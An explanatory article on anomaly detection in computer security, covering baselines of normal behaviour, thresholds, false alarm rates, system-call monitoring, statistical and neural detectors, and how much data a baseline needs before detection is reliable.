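# Anomaly Detection in Security and Its Dependence on Baselines of Normal Behaviour

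## What are anomaly detection and a baseline of normal behaviour?

Anomaly detection is a way of protecting a computer system by looking for unusual activity. Software uses past records to build a baseline, which is a description of the system's normal activity, and raises an alarm when new activity departs from it. Computer security researchers have worked on anomaly detection since the 1980s, applying it first to user accounts and later to programs and networks. Some now apply it to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

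Suppose someone logs in with an accountant's username and password at 3:40 in the morning, from a country where she has never worked. The password is correct, so a credential check cannot distinguish the accountant from a thief who has her password. Only the time and place look unusual. CSF Tools' *AC-2(12): Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage* reproduces a control for this situation from the US government's catalogue of security measures. Under the control, organisations monitor accounts for "atypical usage", such as access at times or from places that do not fit a person's usual pattern. According to the guidance, this may reveal a rogue insider or an attack in progress. The same login could also come from the accountant herself while travelling. Each organisation has to define "atypical" for itself, because the control leaves the definition blank.

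### Baselines, thresholds and error rates

An anomaly detector compares new activity with a *baseline*, a model of normal activity that it builds from past records. The accountant's baseline could simply be a list of the hours and cities of her logins over the past three months. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call this a "profile". In their example, web traffic takes up an average of 13% of a network's bandwidth at the internet border during working hours. Other profiles might cover the number of emails a user sends, the failed logins on a machine or the load on its processor. NIST's page for the *Guide* still lists the 2007 edition as final. The agency circulated a revised draft in 2012 but later retired it, noting in 2022 that the comments it had received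 no longer fitted current technologies or threats.

An *anomaly* is activity that departs from the baseline by more than a set amount, called the *threshold*, whether or not it does any harm. Suppose that the share of web traffic in the NIST example has a standard deviation of two percentage points, and that the administrator sets the threshold at two standard deviations above the average. A reading of 18% then raises an alarm, but a reading of 16% does not. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) define an anomaly in much the same way, but deliberately write "baseline" where others write "normal". The distinction matters because a detector relies only on its records, which may not accurately represent normal behaviour.

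Gates and Taylor list four ways behaviour can depart from a baseline. Three come from earlier work by Roy Maxion and Kymie Tan: an item that has never appeared before, a new sequence of items, and a sequence that has appeared before but only rarely. Gates and Taylor add a change in quantity, which matters most on networks, where a familiar kind of message can become suspicious if it arrives a thousand times a minute.

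Two rates measure a detector's performance. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful events that raise an alarm, and the *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless events that raise one. If thieves make 10 of 1,000 logins, and the detector raises an alarm on 8 of those 10 and on 99 of the other 990, its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 10%. The two logins by thieves it missed are false negatives.

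Neither figure means much until one knows what counts as an event. Gates and Taylor complain that one published detector had a reported false alarm rate of 14%, but readers could not tell whether this meant 14% of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) or 14% of sessions. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) use different units for the two kinds of error. They cut the record of a program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system as it runs, into short sequences. A single harmless sequence that looks anomalous counts as a false positive, while an intrusion counts as missed only if every sequence it produces looks normal.

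Lowering the threshold catches more thieves but also flags more travelling accountants, and raising it does the reverse. Specialists disagree about which error is worse. Sundaram, in *An Introduction to Intrusion Detection*, considers a missed intrusion far more serious than a false alarm, and Scarfone and Mell report that many organisations accept extra false alarms to miss fewer intrusions. Hofmeyr and colleagues considered false alarms worse, because a defender can combine several detectors. If each of *n* independent layers misses an intruder with probability *p*, the intruder gets past all of them with probability *p*ⁿ, so three layers that each miss 20% of intruders together miss 0.8%. False alarms add up, so three layers that each raise ten a day raise thirty in total. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the layers fail independently, and a thief who keeps to the accountant's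 office hours is more likely to get past every layer that checks the time.

### What each style of detection needs in advance

Anomaly detection has two main alternatives, and the three are easiest to tell apart by what a defender needs before detection can begin.

*Signature detection*, also called misuse detection, compares activity with a list of patterns from known attacks. One of Scarfone and Mell's signatures is an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called freepics.exe, which are the marks of a known piece of malicious software. This works very well against that software, but if the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, a signature for the old name no longer matches. Someone must also have already found and described each attack or the weakness behind it. Ko (1995), in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, objected that such weaknesses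 are often subtle and very hard to find.

Ko's alternative, *specification-based detection*, uses written rules for what a system may do and reports whatever breaks them. The rules are based on the program's purpose, the site's security policy and general security principles. Ko tested a prototype at the University of California, Davis, on Unix programs with special privileges, and it caught several known attacks immediately. Many commercial products use a related method, which Scarfone and Mell call stateful protocol analysis. The vendor writes rules for how a communication protocol should work and uses the same rules for every customer. For example, a visitor who has not yet logged in to a file transfer service should issue only a few commands, and a username of 1,000 characters is suspicious if the maximum is 20. The rules take expert labour to write and go out of date when the software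 changes. The detector also misses any attack that follows the rules, such as a flood of individually proper requests that overwhelms a server.

Anomaly detection needs records of ordinary activity, but not a description of the attack or a rulebook. Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded what each program did in normal use, without needing to read its code or understand its purpose. The method is appealing because it can detect attacks that have no signature yet. A machine infected with new malicious software may suddenly send large numbers of emails and open connections that it never opened before. Scarfone and Mell rate anomaly detection as potentially very effective against unknown threats. They also note that most products combine several methods, which is sensible because a known attack is easier to recognise by its signature than by unusual behaviour.

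A defender using anomaly detection still needs advance knowledge, but of normal behaviour rather than of attacks. Companies can share signatures because the attack is the same at each, but they mostly have to build their own baselines because their everyday activity differs.

### Denning's hypothesis

The classic statement of the idea is Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper, *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Denning, then at the research institute SRI International, proposed that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of the system, so a defender could find security violations by looking for abnormal patterns of use. In her examples, someone guessing passwords will produce an unusual number of failed logins. Someone who has got into another person's account may connect at a different time or from a different place, and may browse through directories when the real owner would have been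 editing and compiling programs. An employee who leaks documents might log in at odd hours or send files to a remote printer he does not normally use. Denning also proposed statistical models for measuring such departures from normal use.

Denning recognised that the signs of an intrusion could also come from a user who had changed tasks, learned new skills or mistyped, and from software updates or a shift in the system's workload. Her paper closed with open questions, two of which Gates and Taylor revived nineteen years later: whether defenders can tell anomalies caused by intrusions from other anomalies, and whether the approach catches most intrusions or many leave no abnormal trace. In a paper subtitled "A provocative discussion", they charged that the field had kept building detectors without trying to answer either question. The logical point in their complaint is that Denning's hypothesis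 says an attack will look abnormal, while a security team that answers alarms depends on the converse, that something abnormal will probably turn out to be an attack. The converse does not follow, because, as Denning had noted, new tasks and new skills can also make a user's behaviour look abnormal.

### Frequent, permitted, normal and harmless

Much confusion about anomaly detection comes from treating *frequent*, *permitted*, *normal* and *harmless* as synonyms. Activity is frequent if it happens often, permitted if the rules or the program's own code allow it, normal if it fits the expected pattern for that system at that time, and harmless if it damages nothing the owner wants to protect.

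Rarity, abnormality, lack of authorisation and harm do not always occur together. A yearly audit is infrequent but normal. Failed logins are frequent, but five hundred in a minute on one account are abnormal. An employee who is authorised to open a customer database can do great harm by copying it for a competitor. What counts as harmful also depends on the site. Gates and Taylor point out that a military site may ban peer-to-peer file sharing and treat any trace of it as hostile, while a university may regard it as ordinary.

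Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguished permitted behaviour from normal behaviour. A program's code contains many possible paths, all of which they called "legal", but everyday use follows only some of them. For example, a program that runs out of disk space may execute error-handling code that hardly ever runs, which is legal but not normal. They deliberately left such paths out of the baseline because they wanted an alarm when something had gone wrong with the machine, whether or not an intruder was the cause. In their tests, mail caught in an endless forwarding loop stood out about as clearly as real break-ins did. An administrator would welcome that alarm, but a security team that wants to hear only about intruders would classify it as false.

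An anomaly detector can only separate usual activity from unusual activity, but its owner wants to know which activity is harmful. Sundaram observes that anomalous and intrusive activity only partly overlap, which leaves four possible combinations.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | Staff browse the web in working hours. No alarm, correctly. | Outsiders constantly scan the network for weak points. No alarm: a miss. |
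| **Unusual** | A news story sends a sudden crowd to a website. A false alarm. | New malicious software sends thousands of emails from one machine. A correct alarm. |

Many cases fall into the two cells where the detector goes wrong. As an example of harmful activity that is usual, Gates and Taylor cite a 2004 study by Ruoming Pang and colleagues of traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 remote machines each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses, making about 8 million connection attempts in total, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded. Attackers use such scans to look for a way in, though some sites dismiss them as a nuisance. Gates and Taylor suggested, perhaps only half joking, that defenders should use anomaly detection to pick out the legitimate traffic and examine the rest.

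Unusual but harmless events are routine on networks. In a 1990 study of a university computer science department's network, the anomalies came from a malfunctioning device, a storm of broadcast messages, a new network protocol and a graduate student's project, and none came from an attacker. In 2005 Anukool Lakhina and colleagues sorted the anomalies that their method could detect in network traffic into eight classes. Four were potentially malicious, including worms and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic. The rest included equipment outages, sudden crowds of users and very large transfers between two machines. These findings cover the types of anomaly, not how often each occurs, so a security team can't use them to estimate what share of its alarms will be real.

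Anomaly detection therefore depends on two assumptions, Denning's that harmful activity looks unusual and a second that the baseline correctly records what is usual. Either can fail while the other holds. Scarfone and Mell describe a case where only the baseline is wrong. A maintenance job moves large files once a month, but the detector collects its records between runs, so the next run sets off an alarm even though the staff expected it. Longer records would fix this problem but wouldn't help with the scans at Berkeley, because even a perfect baseline would include them.

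## How does a detector turn past records into alarms?

The designer of an anomaly detector has to choose which activity to record, which features to extract from the records, what kind of model to fit to those features, and where to set the threshold for alarms. A *feature* is a number or category computed from the raw records, such as a user's logins per day. The running detector extracts the same features from each new event and compares them with the model to produce an *anomaly score*. It raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold.

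### Choosing records and features

The choice of records limits what a detector can find. In their 2008 retrospective, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji wrote that the key is to monitor something that is stable in legitimate use but disturbed by attacks. Most earlier detectors had profiled users, and critics said these detectors raised false alarms because people behave erratically.

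Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, instead recorded the system calls of privileged programs such as sendmail, which delivers email. A program does damage only when it runs and makes system calls, and a mail program does a much narrower range of things than a person does. To keep the method simple, they ignored the timing of the calls and their parameters, such as the name of the file a program opens, and accepted that this would hide some attacks. The method misses a thief who logs in with the accountant's stolen password, because the mail program's system calls still look normal.

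A login detector could catch that thief, but it needs different records. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, developed at the bank Wells Fargo, that records the time, device, browser, application and outcome of each login and compares each login with the same user's previous 14 days. Some of its features indicate whether a device or network address is new for that user. Others compare the number of failed logins in the past hour with the user's usual rate.

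One feature measures rarity. If a value has occurred *n* times in a user's *N* recorded logins, and there are *K* possible values, its rarity is

−ln((*n* + 1) / (*N* + *K*)).

Suppose the accountant logged in 60 times over the 14 days, 20 of them between nine and ten in the morning. With the day divided into 24 hours, another login in that hour has a rarity of −ln(21/84), or about 1.4. A login at 3:40 in the morning, in an hour with no records, has a rarity of −ln(1/84), or about 4.4. Adding 1 to each count keeps the score finite for values the user has never produced.

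### Denning's mean and standard deviation

The simplest model of normal activity is an average and a measure of spread. Denning proposed one in her 1987 paper for anything a computer can count or time, such as daily logins, processor use or the interval between two events. From the past values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the detector computes

mean = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

standard deviation = √((*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²) / *n* − mean²)

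and treats a new value as abnormal if it falls outside the range

mean ± *d* × standard deviation,

where the administrator chooses *d*. The detector needs to keep only the number of values, their sum and the sum of their squares. Nobody has to know beforehand how many logins are normal, and each user gets a separate range.

Denning justified the range with Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/*d*² of values lie more than *d* standard deviations from the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. For *d* = 4, that is at most one value in 16. Because it holds for any distribution, the bound is often very loose. If daily logins follow a bell curve, for example, only about one day in 16,000 falls outside the range. An administrator who doesn't know the shape of the data therefore can't tell whether to expect a false alarm every 16 days or every 43 years. The bound also assumes that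 the detector has the true mean and standard deviation, but estimates from a few days of records may be inaccurate.

Suppose a user logs in 10, 12, 9, 11 and 8 times on five successive days. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so an upper limit *d* = 4 standard deviations above the mean is about 16. A day with 30 logins would raise an alarm. But if the detector was still collecting its baseline that day, the mean rises to 13.3, the standard deviation to 7.6 and the limit to about 44. An intruder could then log in 40 times in a day without raising an alarm.

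Applying the same rule to the baseline wouldn't flag the busy day either. Chebyshev's inequality also applies to the six recorded days, so at most one sixteenth of them can lie outside the range. That is less than one day, so none of them can. When *d* = 4, no value in a baseline of fewer than 16 values can lie outside the range, however extreme it is.

Statistics based on the median are less fragile. Ghantasala and colleagues use one to compare users with each other:

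score = (value − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. In the login example, with an alarm at a score of 4, this formula also gives a limit of about 16 for the five ordinary days. Adding the busy day raises the limit only to about 19, because a single extreme value barely changes a median.

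Denning also described four other models. The operational model uses a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of failed passwords. The multivariate model uses combinations of measurements. The Markov process model is based on how often one type of event follows another, and the time series model uses the order and timing of events as well as their values.

SRI International built a more elaborate statistical detector, the Next-Generation Intrusion-Detection Expert System (NIDES). As Javitz and Valdes (1994) explain in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, the system divided the possible values of each measure of a user's behaviour into 32 intervals and recorded how often past values had fallen into each, giving recent behaviour more weight. This let it avoid assuming any particular distribution. In one example, the measure was the number of audit records (log entries) a user had generated in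 the last few minutes. It was between 0 and 10 only 1% of the time and between 20 and 40, the most common interval, 35% of the time.

NIDES added the frequency of an interval to those of all the rarer intervals, then found the point on a bell curve with that total probability in its two tails. The 0 to 10 interval has a total of 1%, which gives an abnormality value *S* of about 2.6. The most common interval has a total of 100% and an *S* of zero. An unusually quiet spell could therefore count as abnormal, as well as an unusually busy one. NIDES combined the *n* measures into a single score,

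*T*² = (*S*₁² + *S*₂² + … + *S*ₙ²) / *n*.

Averaging can hide a single extreme measurement. NIDES capped each *S* at 4 and averaged the squares, so if one of twenty measures is at the cap and the rest are zero, the score is 0.8. Twenty slightly unusual measures, with an *S* of 0.9 each, give almost the same score. The detector can therefore miss a very strange choice of files when the other nineteen measures are ordinary.

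### Counting unfamiliar sequences of system calls

The order of a program's actions matters, so an average would describe its behaviour poorly. Forrest and colleagues therefore built their baseline from short runs of consecutive system calls. Their 1996 version recorded which calls could follow a given call one position later, two positions later and so on. In 1998, Hofmeyr and colleagues stored whole sequences instead, a method that is easier to follow.

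The method starts with a trace, the ordered record of the calls a program made. One of their examples is

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap.

Here "open" opens a file, "read" reads from it and "mmap" maps a file or other data into memory. The detector slides a window of three calls along the trace, one call at a time, and stores every distinct sequence it finds. There are five window positions but only four distinct sequences, because the first and last are the same:

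- open, read, mmap
- read, mmap, mmap
- mmap, mmap, open
- mmap, open, read

These four sequences are the whole baseline. The detector keeps no count of how often each occurred and calculates no probabilities.

Suppose that a later trace is identical except that its sixth call is mmap instead of read. Two of its five windows, "mmap, open, mmap" and "open, mmap, mmap", are missing from the database, so 40% of the windows are mismatches. This percentage works less well for programs that run for weeks, because a short burst of strange calls is a tiny fraction of a very long trace. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore preferred to measure each new sequence's distance from the most similar stored one, which is the number of positions in which the two differ. Both unfamiliar sequences differ from a stored sequence in only one position, so their distance is 1. The detector raises an alarm if a distance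 reaches the threshold.

For sendmail, the researchers sent 112 test messages of different lengths and types, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of ten calls, the database contained 1,318 distinct sequences and took up about 9 kilobytes. The program used 53 different system calls, so there are 53¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, conceivable sequences of ten. Most of these could never occur in a working mail program, but normal use still produced few enough sequences that an unfamiliar one could indicate abnormal behaviour. In live use, such a database grows quickly at first and then more slowly.

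Most of the successful intrusions tested contained at least one sequence that differed from every stored sequence in five to seven of its ten positions. In some runs of an attack that abused an old mail alias called "decode", however, the largest difference was only two positions. A threshold of five would have missed those runs but caught most of the attacks. Lowering it to two would have caught every attack, but in live use it would also flag more harmless sequences that were missing from the database.

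Researchers still use system calls, but usually with neural networks in place of a list of sequences. *LIGHT-HIDS* (Gungor, Kale and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on normal traces only. The network converts each trace into a short list of numbers, treated as a point in space, and is trained to fit the points for normal traces into as small a sphere as possible. A second model then scores how unusual each new point is. LIGHT-HIDS had an F1 score of 0.973 on password guessing but only 0.766 on SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a program's input. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

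### What newer detectors treat as normal

*Distance* methods treat activity as normal if it is close to something in the records. *TAD-Bench* (2025), a comparison of detectors for text, gives the standard example, *k*-nearest neighbours, which measures how far a new point is from the *k* closest recorded points. If the accountant's logins were plotted by time of day and amount of data downloaded, a large download at 3:40 in the morning would be far from all the recorded points. The points could also represent the internal activations of an AI model.

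Distance alone can mislead when some normal activity is more scattered than the rest. If the accountant works regular hours during the week but irregular ones at weekends, an ordinary Saturday login may be far from its neighbours. *Density* methods treat activity as normal if it falls where recorded activity is crowded. One of them, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It treats the Saturday login as normal because other Saturday logins are just as spread out.

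LIGHT-HIDS and the Wells Fargo design both use an *isolation forest*, which finds sparse areas without measuring distances. It repeatedly picks a random feature and a random cut-off, and splits a sample of events in two until each event is alone. An event in a sparse area usually needs few cuts to separate it from the others. The score is

2^(−*h* / *c*),

where *h* is the number of cuts an event needs, averaged over many random trees, and *c* is a typical number for a sample of that size. An event that needs the typical number scores 0.5. For samples of 256 events *c* is about 10, so an event that is alone after only four cuts scores about 0.76.

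Other detectors use a neural network and treat activity as normal if the network can reconstruct or predict it well. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys work from 2019 to 2024 and divides most of it into these two approaches. A *reconstruction* network, such as an autoencoder, compresses each record into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. After training on normal records, it should rebuild similar records well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the anomaly score is the difference between the original and the copy. A *prediction* network is trained to forecast what comes next, such as the next system call in a trace, and its score is the size of its error or its lack of confidence.

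Huang and colleagues argue that such networks work better than older methods on data with many features and complicated relationships between them. Simple statistical methods often assume a distribution that real data do not follow, and clustering methods work poorly when anomalies are not clearly separate from normal data. But the older methods need less computing power and are easier to interpret, which matters to an analyst working out why an alarm went off. Being told that an account normally logs in 10 times a day helps her more than seeing a large reconstruction error.

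Any of these models can describe a single user, a group or a whole organisation. A per-user profile would flag the accountant's first login from another country even if her colleagues travel constantly. A peer-group profile compares her with people in similar jobs, and can reveal someone whose usual behaviour is odd for the role. Suppose an employee logs in to 40 applications every fortnight while colleagues in the same role typically use six, with a median absolute deviation of one. This is normal for the employee, but the median-based score against the peer group is about 23. There may still be an innocent reason, such as a job that spans several departments. The Wells Fargo design lets experts filter out activity that the organisation already expects.

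More features do not guarantee better detection. Ghantasala and colleagues tested a reduced version of their design on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks staged by a team of security testers. The detector scored a randomly chosen attack login higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 73% of the time. Two much simpler methods did so 76% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time.

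### Setting the threshold from the baseline

All these models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. With enough examples of real attacks, a designer could choose the threshold that best separates them from harmless activity. Hofmeyr and colleagues did this for a printing program, setting the threshold low enough to catch the one attack they had. *K^4* (2025), which presents a detector for system logs, calls tuning on labelled examples an "unrealistic luxury" in real deployments. Defenders looking for unknown attacks have only the baseline, so they usually score the baseline data with the finished model and set the threshold from those scores.

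*FourStat* (2026) describes several ways to set the threshold. One adds some number of standard deviations to the mean of the baseline scores, which is Denning's rule applied to scores instead of logins. Gungor and colleagues add two. If the scores follow a bell curve, as they assume, about 2.3% of normal traces will exceed the threshold. If the scores don't, up to 25% could lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, by Chebyshev's inequality. Other rules fit a curve to the most extreme baseline scores and use it to estimate how often harmless activity will exceed a given level.

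A percentile threshold requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. *ContraLog* (2026), another log detector, uses the 95th percentile of its training scores, so 5% of the baseline records would have raised an alarm. About 5% of new harmless records will too if they resemble the baseline. The best percentile for its three test collections was between 96 and 98, but finding it required labelled attacks.

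Ghantasala and colleagues choose the percentile according to how many alarms their analysts can handle. If the system scores 100,000 events a day and the team can review 50 alarms a day, the threshold is the 99.95th percentile of recent scores. This is practical, but it fixes the expected workload rather than the chance of catching an intruder, so the team will receive about 50 alarms even on a day when nobody attacks.

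A stricter rule raises an alarm only if a new event scores higher than every harmless record set aside for comparison. This still produces false alarms. With *N* harmless records and one new harmless event from the same source, each of the *N* + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the new event raises a false alarm with probability 1/(*N* + 1). For 100,000 new harmless events, that means an average of 10 false alarms with 9,999 records, or 1,000 with 99 records.

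Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, showed that the number of records used to set the threshold can change how many false alarms a detector raises. They tested a detector that monitors how programs, files and network connections interact. They kept the trained model and the test data the same but calculated the threshold from the scores of a smaller sample of one day's harmless records. The median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

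Attacks in the data used to set a threshold cause the opposite problem: the threshold ends up too high, and the detector misses attacks. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that in one way of dividing the Los Alamos data, 12.5% of the connections in the threshold-setting period were malicious, compared with 0.6% in the test period. Even if a detector scored every malicious connection above every harmless one, a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from the threshold-setting period would flag only the top 5% of that period's connections. Another 7.5% would be malicious but fall below the threshold, so the detector would miss 60% of the attacks in that period, as well as later attacks with similar scores.

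Errors in the baseline can also corrupt the scores before anyone sets a threshold. If an intrusion occurs while Hofmeyr and colleagues' method is recording, the database stores the intrusion's sequences, and an exact repeat produces no mismatches. In a nearest-neighbour detector, the recorded intrusion becomes a neighbour for the next one, and a reconstruction network may learn to rebuild it. Leaving harmless activity out of the baseline raises scores instead. If the accountant took no business trips during the learning period, any of these detectors will score her first login from abroad as unusual.

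## How much data is needed before detection is useful?

A new detector starts with an empty baseline, so every login, email and program is unfamiliar. It floods the security team with false alarms if it starts raising them immediately, but if it first waits through a *learning period* to gather enough records, it misses any attack during that time.

Microsoft Defender for Identity, which monitors the servers that handle an organisation's logins, lets administrators choose between waiting for a baseline and risking more false alarms. One of its alerts detects unusual queries about users and groups, which attackers make to find accounts with high privileges. By default, according to Microsoft, this alert is inactive for about a month while the product learns which computers normally make such queries. If an administrator picks a lower threshold, the alert works immediately, but Microsoft warns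 that lower thresholds produce more alerts and advises careful thought before changing them. A test mode sets every threshold to its lowest level for up to 60 days. If an intruder makes such queries in the second week, this alert misses them under the default setting, though with a lower threshold staff may still overlook the alert among false alarms.

How long a team should wait before relying on detection depends on how low a false alarm rate it needs. Calculating how much normal activity the baseline still lacks, how strict a threshold the records can support, and how much testing it takes to show that false alarms are rare can help a team estimate this wait.

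### How much normal activity is still missing

Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever it meets a kind of event that its baseline lacks, such as a new sequence of system calls. Its false alarm rate is then the chance that the next harmless event is of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives this chance without anyone having to know how many kinds exist:

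chance that the next event is new ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events seen).

If one recorded event is set aside at random, it will be new to a detector that has seen only the others when its kind appears just once in the records. If 40 of 1,000 recorded events are one-offs of this sort, the chance of setting aside a new one is 4%. The next event to arrive is in much the same position, so its chance of being new is also about 4%.

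If the team freezes the baseline at that point and the system produces 5,000 harmless events a day, the detector will raise about 200 false alarms a day. That number won't fall over time, because a frozen baseline doesn't add new kinds of events. Adding each new kind as it appears would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also learn to treat an intruder's actions as normal.

More data helps, at a rate that depends on how much rare activity the system has. If an activity makes up a share *p* of all events, the chance that it is absent from *n* independent events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An activity that occurs once in 1,000 events has a 37% chance of being absent from the first 1,000 events and a 5% chance of being absent from the first 3,000. On average it adds *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the false alarm rate, and this is never more than 1/(2.72*n*), whatever the value of *p*. A system with *K* kinds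 of normal activity therefore has an expected false alarm rate of at most

*K* / (2.72*n*).

With 1,000 kinds of event, about 370,000 events are enough for a rate of 1 in 1,000, even in the worst case. A system in which a few common activities account for nearly all events needs far fewer.

Both formulas assume that events are independent and that the mix of activities stays the same. Real events often come in bursts, which makes the Good–Turing estimate too low. If a printer fault produces the same strange event 30 times in a minute, the event doesn't count as a one-off, even though the fault happened only once. The baseline may lack many similar faults, and the estimate doesn't account for them.

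### How strict a threshold the records can support

A detector that scores events, instead of looking for new kinds, faces a different limit. Even the strict rule in the previous section, which flags only events that score above all *n* harmless records, has a false alarm rate of 1/(*n* + 1). A *conformal* threshold extends this rule to any rank. The detector compares the new event's score with the *n* harmless scores and calculates

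*p*-value = (1 + number of harmless scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1).

The detector raises an alarm if a login's *p*-value is no greater than the false alarm rate the team has chosen. Suppose a login scores higher than all but four of 999 harmless logins. Counting the login itself, its *p*-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, so the detector raises an alarm if the chosen rate is 1% but not if it is 0.1%. This method keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen rate on average.

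With *n* records, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1). If a team with 999 records asks for a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector can never raise an alarm, even for a login unlike anything on record. That rate requires at least 9,999 records. The accountant in the earlier example logged in 60 times in 14 days, so collecting that many from her alone would take more than six years. A hundred people with similar habits would produce enough logins in a little over three weeks, but the detector would then compare her with the group instead of her own past logins.

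These records also have to be separate from the ones used to fit the model, because a model tends to give lower scores to data it was fitted to. The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average over all the sets of 9,999 records that the team might have collected. For any one set, there is a 5% chance that the detector's long-run false alarm rate is above 3 in 10,000.

The guarantee holds only if the old and new harmless events are exchangeable, meaning that their order of arrival carries no information. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independence, but a software update or a holiday season is enough to break it. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, not missed attacks.

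### How many harmless events it takes to prove a low rate

Before relying on a detector, a team can check that false alarms are as rare as intended by running the finished detector on harmless events and counting the alarms. If the true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance of no alarms in *n* independent events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A team that sees no false alarms in *n* events can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

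A team needs to test a detector on about 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm to show that its false alarm rate is under 1 in 100,000. At 5,000 events a day, that takes 60 days, on top of the time spent building the baseline. If one false alarm occurs, the team needs about 474,000 events in total to reach the same conclusion.

Someone also has to verify that all 300,000 test events were harmless, which is hard. If the team adjusts the threshold in response to a false alarm, it has to start counting again with fresh events, because it has now fitted the detector to the old ones.

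Independence matters even more here than in the other calculations. Suppose automated jobs produce all the events, and each job opens 100 nearly identical connections. Either all 100 raise an alarm or none do. The 300,000 events are then only 3,000 independent trials, and a test with no alarms proves only that the alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000, a bound 100 times weaker than the team might think.

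### Growth of the baseline in live use

In 1998, Hofmeyr and colleagues measured how quickly a baseline grows in real use. For two weeks they recorded the system calls of lpr, a Unix printing program, on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covering 2,766 print jobs. Most of the growth in the database of normal call sequences came early, and for short sequences it barely grew after the first 1,000 jobs.

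To estimate the false alarm rate, the researchers built a baseline from 700 randomly chosen jobs, about three or four days' worth, and tested it on the other 2,066. They repeated this 100 times. On average the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. With 1,400 jobs in the baseline, about a week's worth, the rate halved to one a day.

Doubling the data halved the false-alarm rate, as the *K*/(2.72*n*) formula would suggest. If the trend continued, reaching one false alarm a month would take about 42,000 jobs, or seven months of printing at MIT. But two measurements are weak evidence for a trend, and the researchers were wary of drawing conclusions from one program and one attack.

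They also had reason to doubt that the jobs were independent. When they built the baseline from the first 700 jobs in order, as a working detector would, the remaining 2,066 jobs produced only six false alarms. This was about a third of the rate with a baseline of randomly chosen jobs, and random selection would rarely produce a result so low. Three of the six alarms came from attempts to print on a machine that lacked a necessary file, so they revealed a real fault. The other three came from an unusual but legitimate way of printing a file.

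The baseline for a whole computer takes much longer to build. *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2002) describes pH, a Linux extension that builds a separate profile for every program and slows down programs that behave unusually. Somayaji ran it on four computers for between 22 and 82 days. By the end, only 13% to 30% of the profiles were complete enough to use by pH's criteria. The lowest share was on a university department's mail and web server, where many people ran different programs for short periods.

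pH lacked usable profiles for some important programs. On Somayaji's home computer, the program that accepts remote logins still had no usable profile after 22 days, so pH did not protect it directly. Large programs such as the Emacs editor and the Mozilla browser also had none. The program that runs the graphical display did get a usable profile, but only after several months and billions of system calls. Over the next ten days it made more than a billion further calls, and only one was anomalous.

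### Why elapsed time counts as well as volume

Somayaji's pH used both a count of system calls and elapsed time to determine when a program's profile was ready. The program had to make more than four times as many calls as it had made when it last did something new, and then go a further week without doing anything new. Somayaji rejected using either measure alone. With only a call count, a busy program could appear stable within seconds and set off false alarms a few minutes later. A program that hardly ever ran would appear stable if pH counted only days, because it had done nothing.

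pH recorded more anomalies after a shorter wait. On the home computer, Somayaji first used a two-day wait and a less demanding call count, and pH recorded about 53 anomalies a day. In a later run on the same machine, with the week-long wait and the stricter count, it recorded about 12 a day. Part of the drop came from monitoring less, since usable profiles fell from 161 to 80, but anomalies per usable profile also fell by more than half.

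Collecting more events can't make up for a short collection period, because activity follows the calendar. Ten thousand events from one Tuesday don't show what is normal on Sundays, at the end of the month or during the annual audit. On the home computer, all 19 programs in the folder for daily jobs had usable profiles after 22 days, but none of the 8 in the folder for weekly jobs did. Somayaji suggested either waiting long enough to include such jobs or running them by hand during the learning period. Running them by hand is quick, but somebody has to know that the jobs exist.

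A detector needs data from at least one full cycle of the activity it monitors. A single week contains one Monday, so the detector can learn how busy that Monday was but not how much Mondays vary. Three or four weeks give a rough idea of the variation. By the same standard, month-end accounting requires three or four months of data, and a yearly audit requires three or four years, by which time the system will probably have changed.

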